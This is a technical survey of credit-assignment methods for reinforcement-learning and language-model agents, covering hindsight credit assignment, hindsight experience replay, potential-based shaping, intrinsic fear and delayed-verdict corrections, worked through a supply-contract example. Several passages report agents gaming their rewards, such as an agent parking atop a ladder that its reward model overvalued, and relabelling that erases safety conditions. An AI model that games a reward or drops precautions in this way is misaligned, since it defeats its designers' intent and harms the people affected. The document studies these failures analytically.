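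Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, state-conditional HCA is the same as REINFORCE, apart from how it handles the immediate reward. Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward instead of the state. Its hindsight ratio measures how much more likely the agent was to get this reward after taking the action than under its usual policy. The action's contribution is this ratio minus 1, so an irrelevant action gets exactly zero.

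In a simplified setting with one choice at the start and one reward at the end, variance provably falls as the outcome description contains less information about earlier actions. The reward alone gives the lowest variance of any description that still determines the reward.

The main test of COCOA was a corridor in which an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples of varying value, and then needs the key to reach a treasure. With 100 steps between key and door and exact probabilities, COCOA learned the task almost immediately, as fast as a method with perfect knowledge of every action's value. Both versions of HCA barely improved on REINFORCE. The state included whether the agent had the key, so HCA credited every apple to the decision about the key. COCOA also kept its lead when a neural network learned the probabilities, and it performed fairly steadily as the corridor grew longer,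 while the other methods got worse.

Different causes can produce rewards of the same size, so size alone can be a poor guide to the cause. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, the version of COCOA that uses only the reward's size did noticeably worse. Suppose a machine breakdown that also costs 20 occurs in 30% of seasons, regardless of the contract. After a loss of 20, the classifier then gives the cheap contract a probability of only 0.667, because it can't tell the two kinds of loss apart. A second version of COCOA avoids this problem by learning features of whatever produced the reward.

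### Noise in the immediate reward

COCOA applies the hindsight ratio only to later rewards. It credits the immediate reward entirely to the action just taken, as REINFORCE does. Ramesh and colleagues found that when immediate rewards are random, the credit from them can outweigh all other credit.

The researchers demonstrated this with a 50-step task modelled on deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. Only the first action matters, and it affects only the last reward. At every other step, the agent gets a random reward several times larger. COCOA reinforces whichever action coincides with a good random reward. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, it learned much more slowly than the researchers' method, R-HCA (Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment).

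R-HCA also applies the ratio to the immediate reward, by starting the sum at k = 0. In a single-step task, the variance of COCOA's update equals that of R-HCA's plus the variance from sampling the action, so R-HCA's variance is never higher. It is also never higher when the only reward comes at the end of an episode. In a simulated choice between two actions with very noisy rewards, R-HCA's variance was 0.11 and COCOA's was 5.99. This guarantee doesn't extend to tasks with rewards throughout an episode, and the paper constructs one in which COCOA has the lower variance. R-HCA makes no difference to the contract example, where an immediate reward of 8 identifies the cheap contract with certainty.

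To find out when hindsight is worth using, Ramesh and colleagues built a game in which a paddle must catch a falling fruit but freezes after a set number of steps. Freezing the paddle earlier lengthens the delay between the last useful action and the result. They varied this delay and the size of the random rewards separately, with ten runs per setting.

With large random rewards, R-HCA did well at every delay. A standard actor-critic method failed almost entirely when the paddle froze after 4 of the 39 steps, and caught up with R-HCA only when the paddle never froze. With small random rewards, the actor-critic method did best at nearly every delay. Hindsight was therefore worthwhile only when there was both a long delay and large random rewards. A supply contract whose effects appear after months of price swings would meet both conditions.

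In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a spacecraft gets frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and leg contact, all the hindsight methods did much worse than the other methods. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that their classifier couldn't identify which action had produced a reward with so many components.

### Estimating the probability for a language model

All these experiments involve only a few possible actions. But a language-model agent acts by writing text, so it may never produce the same action twice, and a classifier can't list the options. Four methods from 2026 estimate the ratio or a similar quantity. Each adds the result to the advantage from GRPO, which gives every step of a run the same credit.

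*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced HCAPO. After a run ends, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and uses the same model to calculate how probable each recorded action now is. The model doesn't generate any new text, so this step takes only about 8% of training time. HCAPO then divides each action's score by the run's average score, limits the result to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the discounted final reward.

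Dividing by the run's average is a shortcut, because HCA's formula divides by the action's original probability. Tan and colleagues justify it by pointing out that an action's hindsight probabilities, averaged over all possible outcomes, equal its ordinary probability. But HCAPO averages over different actions under one outcome, so this equality doesn't apply. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that for tasks that either succeed or fail, the exact ratio ranks the actions available in one state by expected reward. That gives no reason to compare scores for actions taken in different states.

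*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, October 2026) restores the missing probability. The model scores each action twice, with and without the final observation in its prompt, and RELACE divides one score by the other. It then divides this ratio by the run's average ratio and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.

The difference can reverse the ranking. For example, a routine action might have a probability of 0.9 both before and after the outcome is known, while a decisive action's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

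| | Routine action | Decisive action |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratio | 1 | 2 |
| HCAPO's weight, before limits | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| RELACE's weight | 0.8 | 1.2 |

HCAPO gives more credit to the routine action because it was always likely. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a request, Chakrabarti and Indurthi found that weighting by the hindsight score alone gave a success rate of 75.8%, compared with 79.4% for the full method. The full method's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the 3.6-point difference supports the correction but is not conclusive.

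*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) addresses the problem that two differently worded actions can mean the same thing. Its method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), uses a small embedding model to turn each situation and action into a point, so that similar intentions lie close together. It then calculates the least total movement needed to shift the points from all runs onto those from successful runs (the Wasserstein distance). That calculation also produces a score for every point, which is higher where successful runs are concentrated. The scores vary smoothly between similar actions, which limits their variance but introduces some bias.

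In GraphHCA, from September, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating action probabilities altogether. They prove that if each action has a fixed result and the task either succeeds or fails, the hindsight ratio is

probability of success from the next state / probability of success from the current state

Suppose success means a season without a shortage. The probability of success is 0.7 before the buyer chooses, 0.5 after signing the cheap contract and 0.9 after signing the secure one. Dividing each probability after signing by the probability before gives ratios of 0.714 for the cheap contract and 1.286 for the secure one. Bayes' rule gives the same ratios from the probability of each contract in a season without a shortage. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of the ratio, so the cheap contract gets −0.34 and the secure one gets 0.25.

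To estimate these probabilities, GraphHCA merges identical states from eight runs of the same task into one graph and passes successes and failures backwards through it, multiplying by 0.95 at each step to penalize detours. For a task with a reward of 1 or 0, the probability of success is also the value function V, so GraphHCA uses hindsight to estimate the same quantity as temporal-difference learning. Its results therefore support good value estimates in general as much as they support hindsight. The method relies on runs passing through the same states, which is common in a text game but unlikely in a real supply chain.

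### How large are the gains?

Three of the four methods were evaluated on the same two benchmarks, ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop, using the same two base models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates in percent, with each paper's reported GRPO result in brackets.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
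| HCAPO | 87.0 (72.8) | 91.4 (77.6) | 68.5 (56.8) | 73.8 (66.1) |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 (71.1) | 96.9 (73.4) | 81.3 (64.1) | 82.4 (75.4) |
| RELACE | 96.4 (77.9) | 97.7 (83.3) | 79.4 (71.4) | 82.3 (75.0) |

GraphHCA has the largest gains on ALFWorld, partly because its GRPO baseline is the weakest. For the 7B model, the GRPO baseline ranges from 73.4% to 83.3% across the three papers. GraphHCA and RELACE score within two points of each other in every comparison, which is too close to rank them. Both clearly beat HCAPO, although neither paper reran it. Zhu and colleagues also tested a model that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban from images, and its success rate rose from 71.1% with GRPO to 84.0% with their method.

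GiGPO is a better baseline than GRPO for testing HCAPO's use of hindsight probabilities, because it also gives each step separate credit but doesn't use those probabilities. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, HCAPO beat GiGPO by only 0.3 and 0.6 points on ALFWorld, and by 3.5 and 1.0 on WebShop. Most of HCAPO's gain over GRPO may therefore come from giving each step separate credit, with or without hindsight.

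RELACE's lead over GiGPO is larger, at 3.4 to 5.6 points on ALFWorld and WebShop, but the two methods used different discount factors, 0.6 for RELACE and 0.95 for GiGPO. With a discount factor of 0.6, a success ten steps away counts for only 0.6% of its full value, which strongly favours short routes. Chakrabarti and Indurthi don't report results for GiGPO at 0.6, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the hindsight ratio.

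Jiang and colleagues tested HPO on questions that require search and on TextCraft, a game about crafting items. With a 7B model, HPO averaged 44.1% accuracy across seven question sets, compared with 39.5% for GRPO, and succeeded on 93% of TextCraft tasks, compared with 87%. A variant that compares runs with a fixed collection of earlier successes did about as well as HPO with the 7B model and better with a 3B model. This variant can also learn when none of the current runs succeeds.

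HCAPO was tested on the same seven sets of questions. Its paper reports an average of 48.3% for the 7B model, but the seven scores average 47.3%, almost the same as GiGPO's 47.2%. HCAPO's lead over HPO comes entirely from one set, Bamboogle, where HCAPO scored 69.0% and HPO 40.8%. On the other six sets, HPO is slightly ahead, averaging 44.6% to HCAPO's 43.7%. GiGPO scored 68.9% on Bamboogle in the same comparison as HCAPO, which suggests that the test setup differed between the HCAPO and HPO papers.

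### Dividing up an outcome without judging it

Hindsight credit assignment takes the reward as given and divides it among earlier actions, whereas re-scoring by an evaluator can change the judgement of the outcome itself. For example, if the reward leaves out a shortage at a hospital, the classifier may still correctly infer that the buyer probably signed the cheap contract, but the contract's share of the loss is 0.3 × 1.667 × 0 = 0.

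The two approaches could be combined by having an evaluator assign a penalty for the shortage and using a hindsight ratio to divide it among earlier decisions, but none of these papers tests this. The division would also be only as accurate as the state description. If the buyer acted on a private tip, the ratio would reflect the tip as well as the contract, and separating their effects would require deliberate intervention. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

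Two design choices also make the language-model methods HCAPO and RELACE better at tracing success than harm. First, both multiply the final reward by the weight, so a failed run with a reward of 0 gives 0 for every action, and the weights can't single out the mistake. Second, both remove any negative step-level correction in a successful run, to protect useful actions from noise. If a season counts as a success because the buyer met its targets, a harmful contract signed that season can lose extra credit but never receive a penalty from this part of the score. GraphHCA has neither restriction, and can penalise a step that makes success less likely even if the run succeeds.

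The benchmarks wouldn't reveal a problem with delayed harm, because they reward only task success. For example, an ALFWorld agent succeeds when the cooled potato is on the dining table, and a WebShop agent succeeds when it buys a shirt of the right colour, size and price. The episode ends there, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the score. In RELACE's tests, episodes last at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

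Training for success alone may even remove precautions. On WebShop, HCAPO shortened the average run from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, which Tan and colleagues attribute to fewer redundant actions, defined as those with a hindsight score of 0.9 or lower. If a buyer's reward leaves out shortages, checking a supplier's delivery record could easily count as redundant.

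## How do hindsight experience replay and reward shaping differ from re-scoring?

Re-scoring changes the rewards for a finished attempt while keeping the agent's goal, and it can change which policy is best. Hindsight experience replay (HER) also looks back at a finished attempt, but it replaces the goal with the result the agent reached, so the agent can learn from a failure. Reward shaping also changes the rewards the agent trains on, by adding extra ones to guide it, but the standard form doesn't change which policy is best.

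### Learning from a missed shot

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it still contains information about how to hit that spot.

HER needs a policy that takes a goal as part of its input. After each attempt, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal and its reward. It then stores the same step again with a different goal, usually a state that the agent reached later in the attempt, and recalculates the reward for that goal. This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do.

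Suppose an agent has to turn on three switches and gets a reward of −1 for every step that doesn't complete the task. It turns on the first two and runs out of time, so both steps earn −1. If the algorithm replaces the goal with "first two switches on", the same steps earn −1 and 0, and the agent has an example of success. In the 2017 tests, a standard Q-learning network solved puzzles of this kind with up to 13 switches, and adding HER raised the limit to 50.

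Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and place a box. The learning algorithm failed at all three tasks without HER and solved them almost perfectly with it. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise in the box's position. These results are more than nine years old and matter mainly as the origin of the method.

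In the contract example, suppose the goal is to avoid a shortage during the season, but the cheap contract leads to one. HER stores the season both as a failure to avoid a shortage and as a success at reaching one. The second record is harmless as long as nobody sets a shortage as the goal, but it doesn't penalise the contract. Re-scoring would keep the original goal and lower the contract's score, even if signing it had looked like a success at the time.

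### Why lucky routes look reliable

Relabelling can badly mislead an agent when its actions have random results. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, demonstrate this by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. The action is a poor way to reach any particular goal, but wherever the agent lands, HER records the jump as a successful way of getting there. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time.

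They also prove that HER has no such bias when every action has a fixed result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. This helps explain HER's success with simulated robot arms.

The same supply contract can lead to a shortage in some seasons and not in others. Suppose a buyer signs it in 100 seasons, each time with the goal of avoiding a shortage. HER stores each season once with that goal and four more times with the actual outcome as the goal. (Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results with four or eight relabelled copies.) The extra copies of good seasons count as successes at avoiding a shortage, but the extra copies of bad seasons are stored with a different goal, so they don't count as failures to avoid one.

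| | Cheap contract | Secure contract |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons without a shortage | 50 | 90 |
| Seasons with a shortage | 50 | 10 |
| Stored successes at avoiding a shortage | 250 | 450 |
| Stored failures | 50 | 10 |
| Apparent risk of a shortage | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Expected return at the apparent risk | 4.67 | 4.57 |
| Actual expected return | −2 | 3 |

A buyer who calculated returns from these records would narrowly prefer the cheap contract. The mistake grows with the share of relabelled data: with eight copies, the apparent returns would be 6 and 4.76.

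*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias. In one of its tests, HER sent a robot along a short path through an area that had a 75% chance of stopping it, although a longer path was safe. In another, a simulated car learned to run red lights.

The USHER correction gives less weight to outcomes that relabelling has made too common. Suppose all the cheap contract's records have the goal of avoiding a shortage. In half of them, the algorithm picked that goal at random, and in the other half it assigned the goal because the season ended without a shortage. Shortages occur in 50% of the first half and none of the second, so they occur in 25% of all the records. USHER would give each record with a shortage a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 2/3. The weighted shares are then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which restores the true 50% risk of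 a shortage.

USHER has to estimate the probabilities behind these weights with a neural network, and each update needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER. A simulated robot that threw a ball in unpredictable wind succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On a physical robot that had to drive around obstacles, USHER reached six of ten goals and HER reached four, but there were too few trials to tell which method is better. The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant to what happens next, but a buyer rarely does.

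Blier and Ollivier directly calculate the effect of reaching a goal instead of relabelling attempts, which removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier. Schramm and colleagues reject an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, because its proof assumes that the next state is independent of the substituted goal. HER takes that goal from what happened later, so the two are not independent.

### Rewriting the request for a language model

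A language-model agent's goal is usually a written request, so relabelling means writing a new request that the failed attempt would satisfy. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) does this for agents that use websites and software tools. One language model writes the new request, a second checks it against the record of the attempt, and the agent trains on the pairs of request and record that both models accept.

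On 200 held-out web tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 17.8% of the time after training only on successful runs, and 26.5% when the training data also included relabelled failures. With the same failures but no relabelling, it succeeded 13.9% of the time, so the gain didn't come just from more data. Relabelling 3,000 runs cost $2.98.

Ding's examples also show that the new request can omit conditions the user set. One user asked for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 pm on Sundays and had vegan options. The agent found no starred restaurant, so the new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. Because this request omitted the star and the Sunday hours, the checker treated those conditions as "satisfied vacuously".

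In another example, the user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that had not been updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered out the eight recent ones and reported that none were old, apparently overlooking the other three. The new request was for all open issues, and both models accepted the run as a success. But the agent mentioned only eight issues in its final summary, so its answer was still wrong.

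Three human annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted web examples valid, so errors like this may be rare. But the annotators checked only whether the run satisfied the new request, and they didn't see the original one. A valid label can therefore remove a condition meant to prevent harm. If a buyer asks for a supplier with a reliable delivery record and the agent finds only a cheap one, the run could become an example of how to answer "find a cheap supplier". AgentHER filters out runs with invented observations and other major errors, but it classifies a broken constraint as minor. The training data does keep some information about the failure, because part of the training teaches the model that the run fits the new request better than the original one.

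In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) let the model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. Their method, ECHO, keeps the rewritten plans in the agent's notes instead of training on them. For example, an agent that failed to pick up a grey key had passed a grey star on the way, so ECHO wrote a plan for picking up the star. In a simulated grid of rooms, agents using ECHO received 80% more reward on average than an agent that reasoned and acted without such notes. When the researchers gave the agent 40 of the rewritten plans to follow, it reached the goal 34 times. But the older method Reflexion was more accurate on questions that required information from several simulated colleagues.

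ECHO keeps the shorter of two plans for the same goal. This saves effort, but it could remove useful precautions, such as checking a supplier's record, because they make a plan longer.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) relabels failed attempts by robots that follow written instructions. GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group fails. In that case, the method uses a vision-language model to describe what one attempt achieved, then scores the whole group with that description as the new instruction. The model can also output that the robot achieved nothing. Within 160 training attempts, a physical robot's success rate rose from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% under GRPO.

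In a simulated task, the robot had to close a microwave, and one of the new instructions was to pull the door open. Practising the opposite seems to have helped, as the robot reached 60% success while GRPO stayed at zero. But if opening the door were dangerous, the attempt would need a penalty, and relabelling would reward it. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish their method, which changes the instruction, from reward models, which change how an attempt scores on the original instruction.

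The difference also affects what an agent records about its experience. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), a language model turns past runs into a written knowledge base. A failed run produces notes on what went wrong, but if it is relabelled as a success, it produces instructions to follow. Relabelling raised the share of successful runs from half to about two-thirds and improved results on every benchmark, but it also made warnings a smaller share of the notes.

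### Why the best policy survives shaping

Extra rewards can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gives a total of 3 − 2 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two moves forever gets more reward than one that reaches the goal.

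Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, the reward gains

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ = 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, moving forward adds 3 to the reward and moving back subtracts 3. A round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

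The general argument is short. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This telescoping sum works for any number of steps. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices can't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

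Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires the bonus to use the same discount factor as the return and the final potential to be zero. The potential may depend on everything that has happened so far, including which contract is in force.

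Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates include the potential. This kind of shaping therefore works like a first guess, which can speed up or slow down learning but which the agent corrects with enough experience.

### A penalty that the agent gets back

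Suppose the reward includes the loss from a shortage, and a designer knows the odds of one. With γ = 1, the designer sets the potential to 0 before the choice, −10 after the cheap contract, −2 after the secure one, and 0 again once the outcome is known. With this shaping, signing the cheap contract earns 8 − 10 = −2, and signing the secure one earns 5 − 2 = 3. The agent can learn from these rewards immediately instead of waiting for temporal-difference updates to carry the loss back to the choice. When the season ends, the potential returns to 0 and the agent gets the 10 or the 2 back, whether or not there was a shortage.

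If the shortage affects a hospital but is never counted in the reward, the same repayment defeats the purpose. A retrospective penalty can work here if the evaluator learns of the shortage. In the table, the evaluator deducts 20 for each shortage.

| Average over many seasons | Cheap contract | Secure contract |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 8 | 5 |
| Shaping penalty on signing | −10 | −2 |
| Repayment at the end | +10 | +2 |
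| Return with shaping | 8 | 5 |
| Return with a retrospective penalty and no shaping | −2 | 3 |

Under shaping, the agent may avoid the cheap contract early in training, but it still signs it once it has learned the full returns. Re-scoring keeps the retrospective penalty in the return, so the secure contract becomes the best choice.

A penalty that is never repaid can also teach the agent the wrong choice. Suppose the reward already includes the shortage, so the cheap contract is worth −2 and the secure one 3, and the evaluator wrongly blames the secure contract for price swings that cost an average of 6. The secure contract's return falls to −3, and the agent learns to sign the cheap one. If the designer had built the same mistake into a potential, the agent would have got the 6 back. Because shaping with a potential repays its penalties, it protects the agent from bad judgements but can't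 add a harm that the reward leaves out.

For a shaping penalty to be offset, training must also add up later rewards. The loss that Hong and colleagues use leaves those rewards out, so their robot's shaping penalties would never be offset, and the theorem would not apply.

### Shaping with a language model's advice

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) turns a language model's advice into a potential, so that wrong advice can slow an agent down without changing its best policy. The paper argues that any system that trains on such feedback should do the same or explicitly justify not doing so. Hindsight re-scoring might be justified in giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same when the reward leaves out a harm, but the case for doing so is much weaker when the reward is complete.

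Many systems give up the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping. In Eureka and Text2Reward, for instance, language models write the code for a reward function, which need not take the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses at every step can encourage an agent to delay finishing its task. A one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate this way, but it may still change which route the agent prefers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* adds that every extra part of a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

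*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a case of this in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a reward model learned from people's choices between short clips of play. Players have to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the trained agent stopped at the top. The reward model had apparently scored a useful position as valuable in itself. A potential would have rewarded the agent once for getting there. Staying would then have earned γΦ − Φ per step, which is zero or less for a positive potential.

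There is less evidence on how well potential-based shaping works for language-model agents. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for such agents, proves that shaping would preserve the controller's best policy, but all its experiments set the potential to zero and so don't test shaping.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested simple distance-based rewards in 2017, and their robot arm failed every task with them. Sometimes it learned not to touch the box because a clumsy push lowered its reward. However, these rewards replaced the original one instead of adding to it, so the theorem didn't apply to them.

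### Learning to fear the steps before a disaster

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) combines a judgement made in hindsight with a penalty applied before the harm, to stop agents from forgetting past disasters. Once a Q-learning network learns to avoid a cliff, falls disappear from its recent training data, and the network can drift back towards the edge.

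When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. A second network, the fear model, learns to estimate the probability p(s′) that a new state s′ is dangerous. The algorithm then subtracts w × p(s′) from the agent's learning target, where w sets the size of the penalty. Someone has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but doesn't need to know in advance what leads to it.

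The agent never gets this penalty back, so the penalty can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the originally best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, an accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most w × ε. In their simplest game, w was 40. Since the average reward can't fall by more than 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%.

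In that game, a player earns more for standing higher on a hill but dies by going over the edge. Agents with the standard network kept dying periodically, while all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model increased the score and reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, it increased the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as it did without the model. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been sacrificing lives to score more points.

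The warning also has to come early enough. In a pole-balancing task, some agents kept failing because the fear model flagged danger only five moves before the fall, too late to recover. The researchers therefore labelled the last 20 states as dangerous. In the contract example, the labels have to start at the state just after signing, or the agent will learn to fear only the days when a shortage is already unavoidable.

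The fear model can handle the hospital's shortage if someone reports it as a catastrophe. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, which exaggerates the risk when catastrophes are uncommon. If the buyer picks each contract half the time and the examples include only the states just after signing, the estimated risk is 70% for the cheap contract (actual risk 50%) and 21% for the secure one (actual risk 10%). If the penalty applies once, on signing, the secure contract is the better choice when w exceeds about 6.1.

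Fear labels depend on timing, not on causes. A routine freight order placed the day before a shortage counts as part of a dangerous state, just as the contract does. The fear model does not estimate what would have happened without the order.

### The methods compared

The table covers the main methods so far, including RUDDER, which moves a delayed reward to the decision that led to it, and RLHS, which rates advice after simulating its outcome.

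| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Late harm | Missing harm | Misattributed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full returns, as in GRPO | Nothing; all actions share the result | Complete episodes | Yes, within the episode | No | Only on average, over many runs |
| Temporal-difference learning | The predicted return | States the agent can tell apart | Yes, but often slowly | No | Yes, once predictions are accurate |
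| RUDDER | When the reward arrives | A predictor of the total return | Yes, within the episode | No | Yes, if the predictor is accurate |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Each action's share of the reward | The probability of each action given the outcome | Yes, within the episode | No | Yes, unless hidden information affected the choice |
| Hindsight experience replay | The goal | Goals it can check against outcomes | No, and it can understate random risks | No | No |
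| Potential-based shaping | When the agent gets feedback | A potential for each state | Yes, by speeding up learning | No | Helps early on if the potential is accurate |
| Intrinsic fear | The reward near past catastrophes | Labelled catastrophes and enough warning | Yes, if the labels reach back far enough | Yes, if someone reports it | No |
| RLHS | The rating of advice | A simulator of outcomes | Yes, within the simulated period | Yes, if the simulator includes it | No, it rates whole conversations |
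| Hindsight re-scoring | The score of a past action | A record of later events and a sound evaluator | Yes, within the window | Yes, if the record shows it | Only if the evaluator finds the cause |

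## What happens when the verdict arrives after the agent has changed?

An evaluator may have to wait months for the events it needs to re-score a supply contract. Training usually continues in the meantime, so the agent may choose differently by the time the verdict arrives. The trainer can pause until then, but this wastes time and leaves the agent out of date. If the trainer uses only the immediate score and ignores the verdict, harm that appears late is left out of training. The remaining option is to train on the immediate score now and correct it later.

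Advertising companies have faced this choice for years. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes how Twitter predicted clicks on video ads. A click can come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appears. New campaigns constantly change the data, and in internal tests, delaying model updates by even five minutes could badly hurt performance. The system therefore recorded every ad as "not clicked" straight away and added a second record if a click came.

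The same bookkeeping for 100 cheap contracts would first produce 100 records without a shortage, then 50 with one. The apparent risk would be 50/150, or 33%, instead of 50%. Importance weights correct this, much as USHER's weights do for relabelled records. Weighting each shortage record by 1.5 and each of the others by 0.75 makes both groups count as 75 and restores the 50%. In live tests, Ktena and colleagues earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests with corrected training than with uncorrected labels.

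*MTL-MHOL* (2026), a method for predicting online purchases, avoids false "no" labels by dividing the waiting time into windows. It can start training once the first window has passed, and it records a "no" for each window only when that window ends.

### A verdict on an old policy

An agent's training depends on how often the agent takes each action, whereas a click predictor only has to predict probabilities accurately. Suppose the buyer's policy chose the cheap contract 50% of the time at the time of signing, and now chooses it 20% of the time. The verdict on that contract is still true, but the old records contain far more cheap contracts than the current policy would sign. This matters because policy gradient methods are meant to average over the current policy's choices.

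The importance ratio corrects the mix of contracts. It is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the cheap contract and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the secure one. If the agent signed 50 of each under the old policy, the cheap contracts now count as 20 and the secure ones as 80, as if the agent had signed all 100 under the current policy.

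These ratios can become very large. An action whose probability has risen from 1% to 50% has a ratio of 50, so one old record could dominate an update. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which trains one agent on the experience of many copies that may be several updates behind, therefore caps the ratio. With a cap of 1, the buyer's old records count as 20 cheap contracts and 50 secure ones. Espeholt and colleagues prove that the value estimates then settle on those of a policy between the old one and the current one. Here, that policy signs the cheap contract 29% of the time and earns 1.57 on average, compared with 0.5 for the old policy and 2 for the current one.

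Old data can ruin a language model's training even when the ratio is capped. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO's usual capped ratio with no further correction, and varied how often they refreshed the model copy that writes the answers. Doubling the number of updates between refreshes roughly halved the largest safe learning rate. With 32 updates between refreshes, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but was still stable after about 1,400 at 8 × 10⁻⁸.

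Early progress is a poor guide to whether a run is safe. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of eight updates reached a score of 0.34, while a run with a lag of one reached 0.30, but the first run then fell to 0.14. Very short delays may do no harm. In *DORA* (2026), answers that were one update old were correct 55.6% of the time and fresh ones 58.9%, but the gap disappeared when problems of equal difficulty were compared. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update occurs.

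In these experiments, the answers were old but the rewards arrived promptly. A late verdict creates the same mismatch between the agent that produced the answer and the agent being trained. If the verdict comes 25 updates late, the result may depend heavily on the learning rate.

### Queueing the correction

In *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, Raj (2026) proposes training a language model immediately on a quick score from one evaluator. When a slower, better score arrives from another evaluator, such as a human reviewer or a program that tests code, the method corrects the action's advantage.

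1. The policy trains on the immediate score as usual.
2. The action joins a queue, along with its immediate score and the probability that the policy gave it.
3. When the slow verdict arrives, the method subtracts the immediate score from it. The difference is the residual.
4. The method scales the residual and adds it to the advantage in the next update. It doesn't undo the earlier update.

The correction is

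c = g × w × ρ × (retrospective score − immediate score)

Here g is an adjustable gain, normally 1. The age weight w is exp(−Δ/1000) for a verdict that arrives Δ updates late, and ρ is the importance ratio, capped at 1.

Suppose the cheap contract scored 8 on signing and −12 after the shortage, so the residual is −20. The verdict comes 25 updates late, which makes w 0.975, and the probability of signing has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, which makes ρ 0.4. The correction is −20 × 0.975 × 0.4, or about −7.8. It is much smaller than the residual mainly because the buyer now signs this contract less often. (The buffers of Hong and colleagues' robots also bring old actions back into training, but without an importance ratio.)

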